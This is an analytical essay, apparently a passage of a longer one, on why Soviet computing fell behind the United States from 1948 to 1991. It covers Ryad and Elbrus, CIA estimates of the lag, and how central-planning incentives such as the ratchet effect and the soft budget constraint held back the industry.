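# Why Soviet computing fell behind, and what that implies for AI chip controls and state-led AI programmes

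## The Soviet computer industry, 1948 to 1991

The Soviet Union had its own computer industry from the late 1940s until the country broke up in 1991. Its engineers completed one of Europe's first modern computers in 1951. Over the next fifteen years they designed many machines, mostly for scientific and military calculation, that could not run one another's programs. At the end of the 1960s the government committed the industry, together with those of its East European allies, to a single family of machines that could run software written for computers made by IBM, the dominant American manufacturer. By then the Soviet Union was years behind the United States in general-purpose computing, and it did not catch up.

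Most of this history concerns mainframes, large computers that a ministry, factory or research institute shared among many users. A mainframe's central processor does the computing, while its peripherals, such as card readers, tape and disk drives, and line printers, feed data in, store it and print it out. Every processor has an instruction set, a fixed list of elementary operations such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A program coded for one instruction set will not run on a processor with a different one. The operating system starts other programs and divides memory and peripherals among them.

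Engineers built the first computers from vacuum tubes, glass switches that ran hot and failed often. Around 1960 American firms moved to transistors, which do the same switching in a small piece of solid material. In the mid-1960s they began to use integrated circuits, each of which combines several transistors and their wiring on one chip. The industry calls these machines the first, second and third generations.

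### The first machines

Sergei Lebedev, who directed the Institute of Electrical Engineering in Kiev, began work on the MESM, or Small Electronic Calculating Machine, in 1948. It was a stored-program computer, which held its instructions in memory alongside its data and so could be given a new task without rewiring. Britain's EDSAC had begun running as a stored-program computer in 1949, and two American machines had done so in 1950. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979), a survey from a time when outsiders saw few Soviet installations, dated the MESM to 1951 and judged it close to the state of the art. *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001), which drew on Party and Academy of Sciences files in Moscow, confirmed the date. It found that twelve designers and fifteen technicians finished the machine in December 1951, and that it was the first stored-program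 computer to operate in continental Europe.

Lebedev's group had little official help at first. An even smaller team in Moscow, led by Isaak Bruk, built its M-1 computer "semi-legally", according to one participant. Large-scale support came from the military programmes. In January 1950 a secret decree ordered two big machines from two rival organisations, the Academy's Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology and a design bureau of the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction. The Academy's institute soon recruited Lebedev. In September 1950 its director, the mathematician Mikhail Lavrent'ev, told the staff that Soviet computing was ten to fifteen years behind American computing and that they had five years to catch up.

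The ministry's machine, the STRELA ("Arrow"), appeared in 1953 and made the Soviet Union the third country to put a computer into serial production. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, it had 6,200 vacuum tubes, took up 300 square metres, drew 150 kilowatts and performed two to three thousand operations a second. The Academy's machine, the BESM, was the first in a line of fast scientific computers that led to the BESM-6 of the mid-1960s, for years the most powerful machine in Soviet serial production.

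Nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and anti-missile defence took up nearly all the capacity of these first computers. In 1955 a commission recommended that the Academy's one ostensibly civilian computing centre reserve a fifth of its time for unclassified science, but according to Gerovitch the centre hardly followed the advice. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked there in the mid-1950s, remembered bomb designers using the BESM by day and rocket designers using it by night, with perhaps five minutes for the astronomers. Secrecy also limited what computer builders knew about each other's work. "We know more about foreign scientific research than about the domestic one," an engineer at the Academy's institute complained in 1955, referring to work at the rival design bureau. The Soviet Union did not publicly admit to having high-speed digital computers until October 1955, at a conference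 in West Germany. Two months later, a front-page headline in the *New York Times*, quoted in *What Did the Americans Know?*, a survey of American press coverage, ranked the "Soviet Electronic Brain" with the best in the United States.

### Analog machines and cybernetics

The Soviet computing effort at first went more into analog machines than digital ones. A digital machine represents everything, including text, as patterns of binary digits. An analog machine represents a quantity by a voltage or current and solves an equation with a circuit that behaves as the equation describes. For the differential equations of engineering, specialists in the early 1950s could reasonably prefer either. Soviet designers leaned towards analog because the machines were simpler to build and run, did the scientific work then in demand, and were easier for the electronics industry to support. But analog machines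 are of little use for keeping accounts or records. In the United States, firms such as IBM, Burroughs and NCR already sold punchcard calculators and cash registers to offices, and they turned the digital computer into an office machine. The Soviet Union had no comparable business-equipment industry.

The Soviet press attacked cybernetics, the science of control and communication that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948 and that treated machines, living things and societies alike. According to a 2023 account in the online magazine T-invariant, a critic assailed Wiener in a leading literary weekly in 1950, and in 1952 the same paper ran an article calling cybernetics a "science" of obscurantists. Goodman in 1979 called the belief that Stalin's ideologists held back computing itself "something of a myth". Gerovitch's archival work supports him on the machines, since the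 critics who denounced cybernetics praised computers as a real technical achievement, but it suggests that the campaign limited how computers were used. Computer specialists avoided the quarrel by presenting the computer as just a giant calculator. They wrote "storage" where Western authors wrote "memory", and they stayed away from applications in biology and the social sciences.

Opinion turned in favour of cybernetics after Stalin's death in 1953. A leading philosophical journal published a defence of it in 1955, co-written by the atomic project's chief mathematician, and Wiener's book came out in Russian in 1958. Goodman calls what followed a euphoria. Academics founded institutes and drew up long-range plans for a society managed by computer, the popular press took to calling computers "machines of communism", and in 1961 the Communist Party wrote cybernetics into its programme. The officials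 who controlled investment mostly paid no attention. Soviet designers had developed almost two dozen digital models by 1961, but many were one-off research projects, and factories had made only a few hundred units of the others combined. The most important model was the M-20, a vacuum-tube machine used by the armed forces and high-priority plants.

### Who ran the industry

No single body ran Soviet computing. The Ministry of the Radio Industry, one of the large defence ministries, was responsible for most of the mainframe work. Minpribor, the ministry for instruments and automation, made computers to control industrial processes and later took on minicomputers. The two ministries accounted for about 94 per cent of Soviet computing equipment by value in 1971, according to planning figures from recently declassified Party and government files, published in *Production of Computing Technology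 in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026). Both depended on a third ministry, the Ministry of the Electronics Industry, for their circuits. The Academy of Sciences supplied research and some of the best designs, though the institute where Lebedev worked moved in 1961 to the state committee that later became the Ministry of the Radio Industry. Gosplan, the state planning committee, set targets for all of them and decided their funding.

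The Soviet Union also worked through the Council for Economic Mutual Assistance (CEMA, better known in the West as Comecon), which linked its economy to those of its allies. East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia had much smaller computer industries than the Soviet Union, but theirs were in some respects more sophisticated, partly because their specialists had more contact with the West.

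The Soviet Union also imported foreign computers, starting with a British Elliott 802 in 1959. The United States and its allies restricted such sales through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members agreed from 1949 to 1994 on which technology to withhold from communist states. According to the CIA's then-secret memorandum *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), CoCom's rules and separate American controls had so far kept the Soviet Union from getting the equipment to mass-produce integrated circuits.

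### From separate models to a family

Between the late 1950s and the early 1970s, the Soviet leadership came to see data processing, the keeping of records and accounts, as an essential use of computers. Growth was slowing, the share of clerical workers was rising, and planners found the economy increasingly hard to control from the centre. The armed forces also began to see that a small, isolated computer industry could not keep pace with the American one.

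An upward-compatible family is a series of computers in which every program and data file that works on one model also works on all the more powerful models without changes. Goodman gives the example of a small railway yard that tracks its rolling stock by computer. A bigger yard can use the same programs on a bigger machine, and a yard that outgrows its computer can replace it without rewriting anything.

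Prominent Soviet specialists had been asking for a family of compatible computers since at least 1959. The first, the Ural-10 series, consisted of three machines built in Penza from 1965 under the Ministry of the Radio Industry. Programmers found them difficult, and their design was poorly suited to data processing. IBM released its own family, the System/360, at almost the same time, and it soon dominated the market outside the communist countries. Minpribor started a second Soviet family, the ASVT, in 1966–67 and gave two of its models the System/360 instruction set. This first attempt at compatibility with IBM failed because of inexperience and poor circuits.

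### Ryad

The project that replaced these efforts was Ryad (Russian for "row" or "series"), officially the Unified System and abbreviated ES. The CIA memorandum traced it to a reorganisation of the industry in 1964. Bodrova and colleagues use archival evidence to place the turning point later, at a Council of Ministers decree of 30 December 1967. Under the decree, officials planned an output of 24,300 computers by 1975, forty new plants and the reconstruction of fifty-six more. By June 1969 the Party's defence-industry department was reporting that the project had received little more than a third of the planned funds and that construction had missed its first-year target.

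Moscow meanwhile pressed its allies to join. East Germany, Hungary and Bulgaria were the most willing, while Poland and Czechoslovakia had their own programmes to protect. After some argument, the partners chose the System/360 architecture. They built functional duplicates, which ran System/360 software and accepted its data but did not copy its parts or manufacturing methods. The partners divided up the hardware. The Soviet Union took on several of the processors, including the largest, and came to rely on Bulgaria for disk units, Poland for printers and Hungary for graphics devices. About ten thousand people worked on the designs, six thousand of them in the Soviet Union. According to a Soviet official, the whole effort, including the factories, involved several hundred thousand people.

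Production of the Ryad computers began slowly. The ES-1020, the smaller of the first two Soviet models, passed international tests in December 1971, but the Ministry of the Radio Industry built only five of the twenty planned for that year. The circuits had arrived six to eight months late. Customers in 1972 received machines without software, and six machines delivered to Minpribor's organisations that year stood unused. Still, an exhibition in Moscow in mid-1973 showed six of the seven planned models, and several thousand Ryads were in use in the bloc by the end of the decade.

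Design of a second series, Ryad-2, had begun in 1972, before most of the first was in production. It was modelled on IBM's next family, the System/370, and its main Soviet models were ready by 1978. Przhijalkovskiy's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, a participant's favourable account, puts ES machines at about 72 per cent of all Soviet computers in 1979. Components were a persistent problem, he writes. A computer took at least three years to design, so its circuits were out of date by the time a customer received it.

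### Small machines and the last years

In 1974 the bloc's joint commission extended its work to minicomputers, which were cheaper machines for laboratories and factory floors. The resulting SM series used the architecture of the PDP-11, a minicomputer from the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation. Lebedev's old institute developed its own large scientific computers, the Elbrus supercomputers.

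Personal computers came late to the Soviet Union. The best-known early model, the Agat, was a Soviet version of the American Apple. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989) quotes an American visitor to whom Soviet traders offered an Agat in 1984 for $17,000, about ten times the price of an Apple. It also cites reports that the Soviet Union gave up mass production of the Agat because of its cost and poor quality. In 1986 the government created a State Committee on Computer Technology and Information Science to coordinate the ministries' work, and its chairman spoke of making tens of thousands of computers a year. Three years later, a Soviet magazine reported that a shortage of microprocessors, the single chips that contain a whole processor, was hampering production (translated in JPRS, 1990, an American government series of foreign press reports).

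By then Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had loosened state control of trade. New cooperatives and joint ventures with foreign firms began to import personal computers and sell them to Soviet enterprises, which no longer had to wait for the plan to allot them machines. William McHenry, an American business scholar who made three trips to the country in 1990, told Garfinkel (1991) that Soviet users had the full range of machines, from microcomputers to high-speed ones. But the economy was collapsing. In June 1991 McHenry and Goodman wrote in *The Soviet computer industry* that the planned system had proved "far more brittle than almost anyone expected" and that attempts to create a market had fallen well short of people's hopes. CEMA dissolved that month and the Soviet Union in December. The Ryads went out of service during the 1990s.

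### Three explanations

The Soviet lag is the time between a product's appearance at the technological frontier and the start of production of its Soviet equivalent. Writers usually explain it in one of three ways. The first is central planning, in which state bodies set enterprises' output targets, suppliers, customers and prices. Goodman puts most weight on this explanation, because factories had good reason to meet their quotas for processors but little reason to serve the people who used them. The second is the copying of Western machines. Bodrova and colleagues note that many Russian historians condemn the 1967 decision because it made Soviet designers follow IBM and led them to abandon their own work. The third is the Western embargo, which kept advanced production equipment out of Soviet factories. These explanations have overlapped from the start. In a 1971 memorandum, CIA analysts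 described the embargo's effect but also blamed central planning for excessive delay in bringing new components into production.

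## How far behind Soviet computing was, and in what

Writers on Soviet computing use the word "lag" for several different gaps. The Soviet Union was behind the United States in the best machines its engineers designed, the processes its factories used to make the parts, the number of machines it built, and what its offices, laboratories and plants did with them. It was behind by different amounts in each, and progress in one did not always bring progress in the others.

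The most detailed estimates come from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment of civilian equipment. It paired each Soviet product with the American product that did the same job and counted the years between the first deliveries of the two. The results for late 1984 were as follows.

| Product | Estimated Soviet lag |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
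| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 years |
| Large multi-user and real-time software | 5 to 10 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years, with none yet built |

This method has two weaknesses that make the lag look smaller. It counts a first delivery the same whether the factory goes on to make ten machines or ten thousand, and whether or not they work well. The CIA analysts thought that accounting for quantity, quality and value for money would add about four years to the mainframe figure. The method also leaves out anything the Soviet Union had not yet matched. The minicomputer estimate, for example, covers only 16-bit models, which handle data sixteen binary digits at a time. Digital Equipment Corporation had introduced its more powerful 32-bit VAX in 1978, and the analysts expected the first Soviet equivalent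 at the end of 1985, seven years later.

### Design

The BESM-6 is the best evidence that Soviet designers could come close to the frontier. Goodman judged its central processor about as fast as that of the CDC 3600, a scientific computer from the American firm Control Data Corporation, but much less powerful than the firm's CDC 6600 of 1963–64. Wolcott's dissertation, *Soviet Advanced Technology* (1993), draws on interviews with Soviet designers and rates the machine more highly. Wolcott writes that the BESM-6 performed a million operations a second and that only the CDC 6600, at three million, was faster. But the BESM-6 did not pass its state tests until 1967, three years after the CDC 6600 appeared.

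Processor speed is a poor measure of a computer's overall performance, because a fast processor spends much of its time waiting if the rest of the machine cannot supply it with data. The BESM-6 had a small, slow main memory and too few reliable disks, tape drives and printers. According to Goodman, these shortcomings severely reduced the performance of the BESM-6 and every other Soviet computer of the time.

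The gap then widened. In 1969 Control Data introduced the CDC 7600, more than ten times as fast as the BESM-6, which was in full production and had no successor ready. Lebedev's institute was designing the Elbrus-1 and the more powerful Elbrus-2, but according to Wolcott the first took more than ten years to reach series production and the second more than fifteen. Their designers needed new chips, power supplies, cabling and circuit boards all at once. In 1976 the American firm Cray Research brought out the Cray-1, which had a peak speed of 160 million floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a fractional part) a second.

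On paper the Elbrus machines came close to that. *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union* (Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott, 1989) lists peak speeds of 12 million instructions a second for the Elbrus-1 and 125 million for the Elbrus-2. Instructions and floating-point operations are different units, however, and the Elbrus-1 reached its peak only with ten processors. In 1982 a source told the CIA that every Elbrus-1 he knew of had one processor, except one that had two. A Soviet brochure rated the one-processor model at 1.5 million operations a second, hardly more than a BESM-6, and the analysts thought even that was optimistic.

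The PS-2000 was a Soviet machine that divided a calculation among up to 64 small processors. Its peak speed of 200 million instructions a second made it the fastest Soviet computer in series production in the late 1980s, but it was hard to program and worked with short, 24-bit numbers. According to a Soviet article that CIA analysts found more believable than the press reports, it only halved the time an ordinary minicomputer took on a modelling problem.

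In 1989 Goodman and colleagues estimated that ten to fifty Elbrus-1 computers and three or four Elbrus-2s were in use. They suspected that many Elbrus sites relied mainly on a special processor that ran old BESM-6 programs. The BESM-6, whose first mock-up dated from 1964, was still the main machine for Soviet scientific computing.

### Manufacturing process

Because a computer's components limit its performance, a second way to date the lag is by when each new kind of circuit reached production machines, though the result depends on which machines are compared. Goodman dates the first large-scale commercial use of integrated circuits to an American computer of late 1965. A small Soviet computer, the Nairi-3, had them by 1968–69, which suggests a lag of three or four years. But he found no really successful use of them in a medium-sized Soviet machine before 1972–73, which suggests a lag of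 seven or eight. Gilbert (1980), an American army officer, noted in the research paper *Soviet Computers and Cybernetics* that each American generation of computers lasted five to eight years, while the Soviet ones lasted about ten.

CIA analysts thought that Soviet plants had 64-kilobit memory chips in sample production by the early 1980s. By 1984 American and Japanese firms were producing chips with four times that capacity. Soviet engineers also often built a processor from several chips, each handling a few bits at a time, where a Western firm would use one. The analysts attributed this to weaknesses in Soviet chip-making, because a single complex chip demands more of the equipment and of every step in the process.

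Dates of first production also don't show a factory's yield, the share of its chips that work. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA analysts suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. This low output resulted from the process lag and also contributed to it. American manufacturers credited much of their high yield to long production runs, which helped them quickly find the steps that spoiled the most chips.

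Counting modern equipment can overstate Soviet capability. In December 1976 the Soviet Union took over a complete factory in Yerevan that it had bought from Japan. The factory made plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on fine wires. Its rated capacity was 120 million bits a year, more than that of similar plants in Japan, but in its first eighteen months it made fewer than eight million, less than a twentieth of what the rating implied. According to the CIA assessment, the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The Japanese firm stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it handed over the factory.

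Engineers could sometimes work around unreliable parts. Soviet long-range missiles carried three computers doing the same work, while the American Minuteman carried one. Individual computers failed in flight tests, but the CIA knew of no test that failed because the whole set did.

### Volume

In the 1960s the widest gap was in the number of machines built. IBM made more than 14,000 of its 1400-series transistor computers between 1960 and 1963. Goodman estimates that Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its transistor version, the M-220, over about fifteen years. IBM therefore built more than fifteen times as many machines per year in that one product line. By 1970 it had also built more than 35,000 System/360 machines, while Goodman doubts that the total for the Soviet Ural-10 series ever passed 1,000.

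The Soviet figures are outside estimates and can be badly wrong. In 1979 Goodman estimated that over 150 BESM-6s had been built. Ten years later he and his co-authors put the total at about 200, and in 1993 Wolcott raised it to more than 350, partly by including a few more years of production. If the M-20 and Ural-10 figures are too low by the same proportion, IBM's advantage shrinks by half or more but remains very large. The American totals include machines that IBM sold around the world.

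Soviet output rose quickly in the 1970s, though Ryad production in the first half of the decade may have been only a third of the plan. By 1976 the country had more than 25,000 computers and was making over 5,000 a year, according to Gilbert. Goodman wrote in 1979 that Soviet hardware output was second only to that of the United States, including American companies' plants abroad. Such totals count a processor as a computer even if the customer received too little memory to use it well, and Goodman thought memory deliveries were not much more than half the planned amount.

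The gap widened again with small computers. In 1979 Soviet officials hoped to be making 1,000 SM minicomputers a year by 1982. Digital Equipment Corporation, whose PDP-11 was the model for most of them, had installed almost 100,000 PDP-11s by the end of 1981. The difference was larger still for personal computers, but the best-known comparison exaggerates it. Wellman compares the 38.4 million computers of all types in operation in the United States at the end of 1987 with planned Soviet production of tens of thousands a year, and concludes that production differed by a factor of a thousand. But the American figure counts machines accumulated over many years, while the Soviet one covers a single year's output, so the annual difference must have been smaller, though still enormous.

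Very large scientific machines were an exception, because the Soviet disadvantage there lay much more in the power of each machine than in the number built. CIA analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had built five to ten Elbrus computers a year since 1979, while Cray Research delivered an average of seven supercomputers a year between 1976 and 1984. The CIA's figure may be too high, since a later estimate put the number of Elbrus computers in use at ten to fifty.

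### Use in the economy

The gap in computer use is the hardest to put a date on, because no single delivery marks when use began. The Soviet Union was far behind in computers per head, the obvious measure of use. By 1979 Goodman thought this was secondary, because the country was already making more computers than it could properly support. He thought the serious shortages were in software, service and people who knew what a computer could do for them.

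He describes how those shortages affected computer use in the early 1970s. Most Soviet machines could hold only one application program in memory at a time. Programmers wrote mainly in machine language, the numerical code of a particular processor, because the programs that translate more readable languages took up most of the memory. Until the middle or late 1960s, few installations had a fast printer that could print letters as well as numbers. Users also repaired and modified their own machines, so a program written at one site might not run on the same model at another. As a result, people without technical training could hardly use computers, while American firms were selling them to banks and insurance companies.

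Soviet computers varied in how many hours they ran. Soviet press reports collected by Gilbert describe many machines running at less than half their capacity, a problem rooted in the planning system. But Wolcott judged that the BESM-6 probably logged more hours per unit than any other series-produced computer in the world. Soviet scientists used the computers they had intensively, and Soviet computer use lagged most in ordinary administration.

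By the late 1980s even Soviet scientists were well behind in communications. The Academy of Sciences' network, Akademset', linked institutes in nine cities. Goodman and colleagues found that its line from Moscow to Novosibirsk was open about nine hours a day and carried 2,400 bits a second, and that the network had no dedicated email service. By then any researcher at a medium-sized American university could join a network with email. Soviet scientists also had to cope with unreliable disks, late spare parts and a shortage of printer paper.

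### Two American estimates

Two official American estimates seem to describe opposite trends. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) put Soviet general-purpose computers about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s and predicted that the gap would grow. It forecast that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a gap of about fifteen years. However, the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (September 1985) reported that the Western lead in microelectronics had fallen from ten or twelve years in the mid-1970s to between four and six. It attributed most of the gain to Western chip-making equipment, of which the Soviet Union had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces, many of them illegally.

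Both findings can be true because the Department of Defense was describing components, while the CIA was describing complete general-purpose computers, which also need disks, software and years of design work after the chips exist. A country can narrow its gap in chips without narrowing its gap in mainframes, especially if it puts its best chips into weapons. The agencies hardly disagreed about the size of the chip gap in 1985, when the CIA also estimated that Soviet microprocessors were four to six years behind.

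How the lag changed over time is less certain than how large it was. The CIA forecast that the gap would grow from seven years to fifteen, but the first figure is based on the age of new products and the second on the age of machines in use, which are always older, so part of the increase comes from the change of measure. The CIA's 1985 figures show that the first and second Ryad series each arrived seven to eight years after the IBM family it followed. The mainframe lag had therefore been steady when measured by first delivery, though the analysts expected all the main computer technologies to slip by another one to three years by 1986. The Department of Defense's starting point of ten to twelve years is also hard to confirm. The Soviet copies that the CIA matched with American microprocessors came four to seven years after the originals, with no obvious downward trend. The lag may have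 shrunk more for other kinds of circuit.

Both agencies had a stake in the question. The Department of Defense published its paper openly and stated that its purpose was to help protect Western technology. If imported equipment had halved the Soviet lag, the case for stricter export controls was strong. The CIA's reports were secret and written for officials who needed to know what Soviet weapons could do. An intelligence agency is usually more worried about missing an opponent's advance than about overrating one, so the CIA's pessimism about Soviet prospects is somewhat more credible. But the CIA also cared about export controls, and in 1985 it warned of "a major technology transfer problem" in software. The two agencies were not entirely independent sources either. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, enclosed the Department of Defense paper in a letter released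 as *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*.

An American national intelligence estimate numbered for 1983, part of which appears in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, found that the Soviet Union had narrowed the American lead in nearly all key military technologies. It was about five years behind overall, but as much as fifteen years behind in some vital areas of computing. A *Fortune* article of November 1985, archived by CNN Money (1985), reported Soviet gains in six of the Pentagon's twenty most important technologies but ranked all six below microelectronics, computers and software.

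### Whether the industry declined

Soviet computers improved greatly in absolute terms. The M-20 of 1958 performed 20,000 operations a second, and the largest Ryad-2 mainframe, in production by 1982, performed three million according to Soviet figures. Peripheral equipment improved too. According to Goodman, some card readers before Ryad jammed so often that they were out of action half the time, and Ryad was the first Soviet system to make disk storage and printers with Cyrillic letters generally available. CIA analysts acknowledged this progress in 1985 but wrote that Western and Japanese advances had "overwhelmed" it.

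An industry can improve every year and still lose ground. If the performance of the best computers doubles every *d* years and a follower is always *L* years behind, the leader's machines are 2 to the power of *L*/*d* times as powerful as the follower's. Assuming, for illustration, that performance doubles every two years, a steady lag of seven years means a ratio of about eleven to one. That ratio stays the same while the absolute difference doubles every two years. Allowing for quantity and quality raises the CIA's estimate of the mainframe lag from roughly seven years to eleven, which would raise the ratio to about forty-five to one. Small errors in estimating the lag therefore become large errors in estimating computing power.

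The United States is also a demanding standard of comparison, because almost every country was falling behind it. Britain was a strong second in the early 1950s, and West Germany, France and Sweden had all built working computers. By the mid-1960s the American lead over all of them was overwhelming, and most West European manufacturers had trouble competing with American firms even in their own countries, despite some government protection. The Soviet Union had passed each of these countries in volume of hardware by 1979, if Goodman's ranking is right. But West European governments had let American companies take large shares of their markets, so a bank in Paris or Frankfurt could install an American computer however weak its own country's industry was. Soviet customers got few imports and otherwise depended on what the bloc's factories could make.

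## Central planning as an explanation

What the bloc's factories made depended on what planners asked and paid them to do, and Goodman's case against central planning is based on those incentives.

The economist Joseph Berliner had already made a similar argument about Soviet industry as a whole in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976). He looked for the causes in prices, managers' decision rules and incentives, and the way the state organised industry. János Kornai, an economist who worked in communist Hungary, added an explanation of how enterprises that served their customers badly could survive.

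### What the plan rewarded

Soviet industry was a hierarchy, with the Council of Ministers at the top, several dozen ministries and state committees below it, and the enterprises that made things at the bottom. Planners assigned suppliers and customers to each factory, and its managers could do little to change them.

Most targets counted units of output. A computer factory's most important target might be the number of central processors it built, with the number of peripherals much less important. Managers earned rewards for meeting targets and risked stiff penalties for missing them, so they put processors first. They devoted as few resources as they could to installation and repair, especially if the customer was far away or belonged to another ministry.

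Many enterprises also had to report gross output, the total value of their production including the materials and parts they had bought. In *Fallen Behind*, a student journal essay, Chan (2015) points out that bonuses depended on this figure, not on profit. A factory that built the same computer with cheaper parts would therefore have lowered its recorded output.

Prices did not correct this. Soviet managers could not recover the cost of developing a better machine by charging more for it, as Western manufacturers could, because officials far above the factory set the price. Managers also could not shop around for the unfamiliar parts that a new model needed.

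After a good year, planners tended to take a plant's output as proof of what it could do and raised the next target to match. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it gives managers a reason to hold output back. Goodman describes managers who took care not to exceed the plan by much and haggled with the planners for low quotas.

But bad years rarely put an enterprise out of business. Kornai attributed this to what he called the soft budget constraint, the expectation that the state will cover an enterprise's losses. Skidelsky (2007), in *Winning a Gamble with Communism*, describes it as a system in which spending limits exist but nobody suffers much for breaking them. In a market, a manufacturer that keeps selling an old model may lose its customers to a rival and eventually close. The soft budget constraint removed that danger. It did not discourage new products directly, and might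 even have encouraged a few, since the state would also cover the losses from a failed one.

Skidelsky contrasts Kornai with Friedrich Hayek, an earlier critic of planning, who argued that planners could never gather in one place all the knowledge they needed to run an economy. Kornai emphasised incentives. This difference matters for computing because faster machines and better networks might have eased the shortage of knowledge, but they would not have given a factory manager any new reason to please a customer.

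### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A plant has a target of 100 machines a year and can make exactly that many of its present model. Its manager earns a bonus of 40 per cent of salary for meeting the target, another 1 per cent for each machine above it, and nothing for falling short. Switching to a new model would cut output by 20 machines in the first year, and the planners will not lower the target to allow for this. From the second year on, the new model would be easier to build and the plant could make 120 a year.

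| Choice | Year | Target | Output | Bonus (% of salary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 1 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Keep the old model | 2 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Switch to the new model | 1 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Switch to the new model | 2 | 100 | 120 | 60 |

After two years, a manager who keeps the old plant has collected 80 per cent of a year's salary in bonuses, while one who modernises has collected 60 per cent. The ratchet makes this loss permanent, because in the third year the planners raise the target to 120, and the modernised plant must build 120 machines to earn the same 40 per cent that the old one earns for building 100. If the target had stayed at 100, the manager who modernised would have drawn level in the third year and pulled ahead in the fourth.

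This is a generous case, because the new model also raises output. Suppose instead that it runs twice as fast for the customer but is no easier to build. The plant makes 80 machines in the first year and 100 in the second. Because the bonus does not depend on the machine's speed, the manager's two-year total falls to 40 per cent.

The result depends on the planners' refusal to lower the first-year target. Real managers bargained over targets, and one who had concealed enough spare capacity could have switched to a new model without missing the plan. But a manager who used that capacity for the switch would no longer have it when a supplier failed to deliver.

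### How far the argument reaches

Berliner found another obstacle in the organisation of research. Institutes developed new products, then passed them to enterprises to manufacture. Cocks (1978) quotes Berliner's view that this separation was the main organisational part of the problem. The engineers who wanted the new machine had to rely on production managers, who had the incentives just described. Goodman thought that merging institutes and factories into corporation-like associations could substantially improve computing services without disturbing much else.

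Nobody knows how many years of the lag these incentives account for. Berliner warned readers early on that anyone who insisted on "quantitative microeconomic research" would have to study some economy other than the Soviet one. The rules of the plan show what managers had reason to do, but not how many managers did it or how often a ministry overruled them.

Kornai later made a much broader claim in *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010), that capitalism produced every revolutionary new civilian product and the socialist system managed at most to develop new military ones. He counts the computer, the mobile phone and the internet among the products that changed daily life. The pattern is striking, but it does not isolate the effect of planning, because the socialist countries also restricted travel and lived under a Western embargo. Government also contributed to the capitalist record, since the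 American armed forces were a major customer for early computers.

### After delivery

Planning by the number of units produced harmed computers more than most products, because a computer is of little use without spare parts, repairs and programs. American manufacturers put most of their effort into marketing, software and service. Goodman attributes IBM's large share of the mainframe market to the quality of its service, not to better machines.

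Before Ryad, users who repaired their own machines had to hoard spare parts and employ engineers, and many could not find qualified people. The Ryad machines were more complex and so harder for users to maintain. The authorities tried to set up central repair services modelled on American ones, but by the late 1970s these were not working well even in the big cities. A Soviet customer could wait a year to have a faulty part replaced, while an American customer usually waited hours or days.

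The worst reports came from the provinces. In 1977 an economic journal in Tashkent described an agricultural research institute in Uzbekistan that had run an expensive ES-1020 computer for three years in an unsuitable room without air conditioning. The computer overheated and stopped, and dust got at the disks. The institute's machinery worked three hours a day, against a norm of fifteen. At its branch in Bukhara, an older Minsk-32 computer had stood idle since 1974. The newspaper *Izvestiya* reported that mice had eaten a calculator in the town of Kunya-Urgench.

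Newspapers look for bad cases, so these stories cannot show what the average installation was like. American visitors, by contrast, saw sites that Goodman thought were clearly much better than most.

Software had the same weakness. Soviet computer makers supplied only the most basic programs, and users wrote the rest. The United States had thousands of software companies, from one-person firms to IBM, which made money by showing customers what their computers could do. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable. Even program libraries, which collected useful programs and passed them on to other users, rarely worked, because nobody staffed, indexed or checked them properly. American user groups and professional societies let specialists in different companies deal with each other directly, while Soviet programmers would often have had to work across two ministries to do the same.

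Dissatisfied Soviet customers had few ways to put pressure on a supplier. An American customer could refuse to pay, hire a lawyer or buy the next machine from another company. Soviet law in theory let wronged customers sue a supplier, but according to Goodman ordinary customers could only complain in print. The armed forces, the security police and the Party expected better treatment, and their representatives made sure they got it.

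### What a computer might reveal

From the late 1960s the Party pushed enterprises to install computer systems for management. *Catalyzing the Collapse*, a student paper by Curtis, draws on a 1986 study in which McHenry and Goodman found that most of these systems had changed little about how managers worked. Officials had wanted computers to find the best production schedule, cut stocks and give a realistic picture of what each plant could do. But in the mid-1980s such optimisation made up only 1 to 5 per cent of the tasks the systems ran. Enterprises used them mostly for accounts and statistics.

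Lack of training was one reason. Another was that many managers did not want a realistic picture of their plants. They hoarded supplies, understated their capacity and overstated their results to protect themselves against next year's target. The computer systems were meant to help enterprises follow the official rules, but McHenry and Goodman wrote that enterprises that did so "risk cutting their own throats".

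Managers also had illegal or half-legal business to hide. Suppliers often failed to deliver what the plan had promised, so enterprises kept running by making private deals with other firms and paying "expediters" to obtain what was missing. Recording these dealings on a computer would have left a trail for auditors, but a system that omitted them would have been little help in running the plant. Goodman suspected that such difficulties lay behind a 1978 *Pravda* article about a computerised management system that its owners had put up for sale.

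This evidence bears more directly on planning than the poor repair service does, because it concerns demand. American businesses bought computers to learn more about their own operations, but a Soviet manager who did the same could end up worse off if the ministry also got the information.

### OGAS

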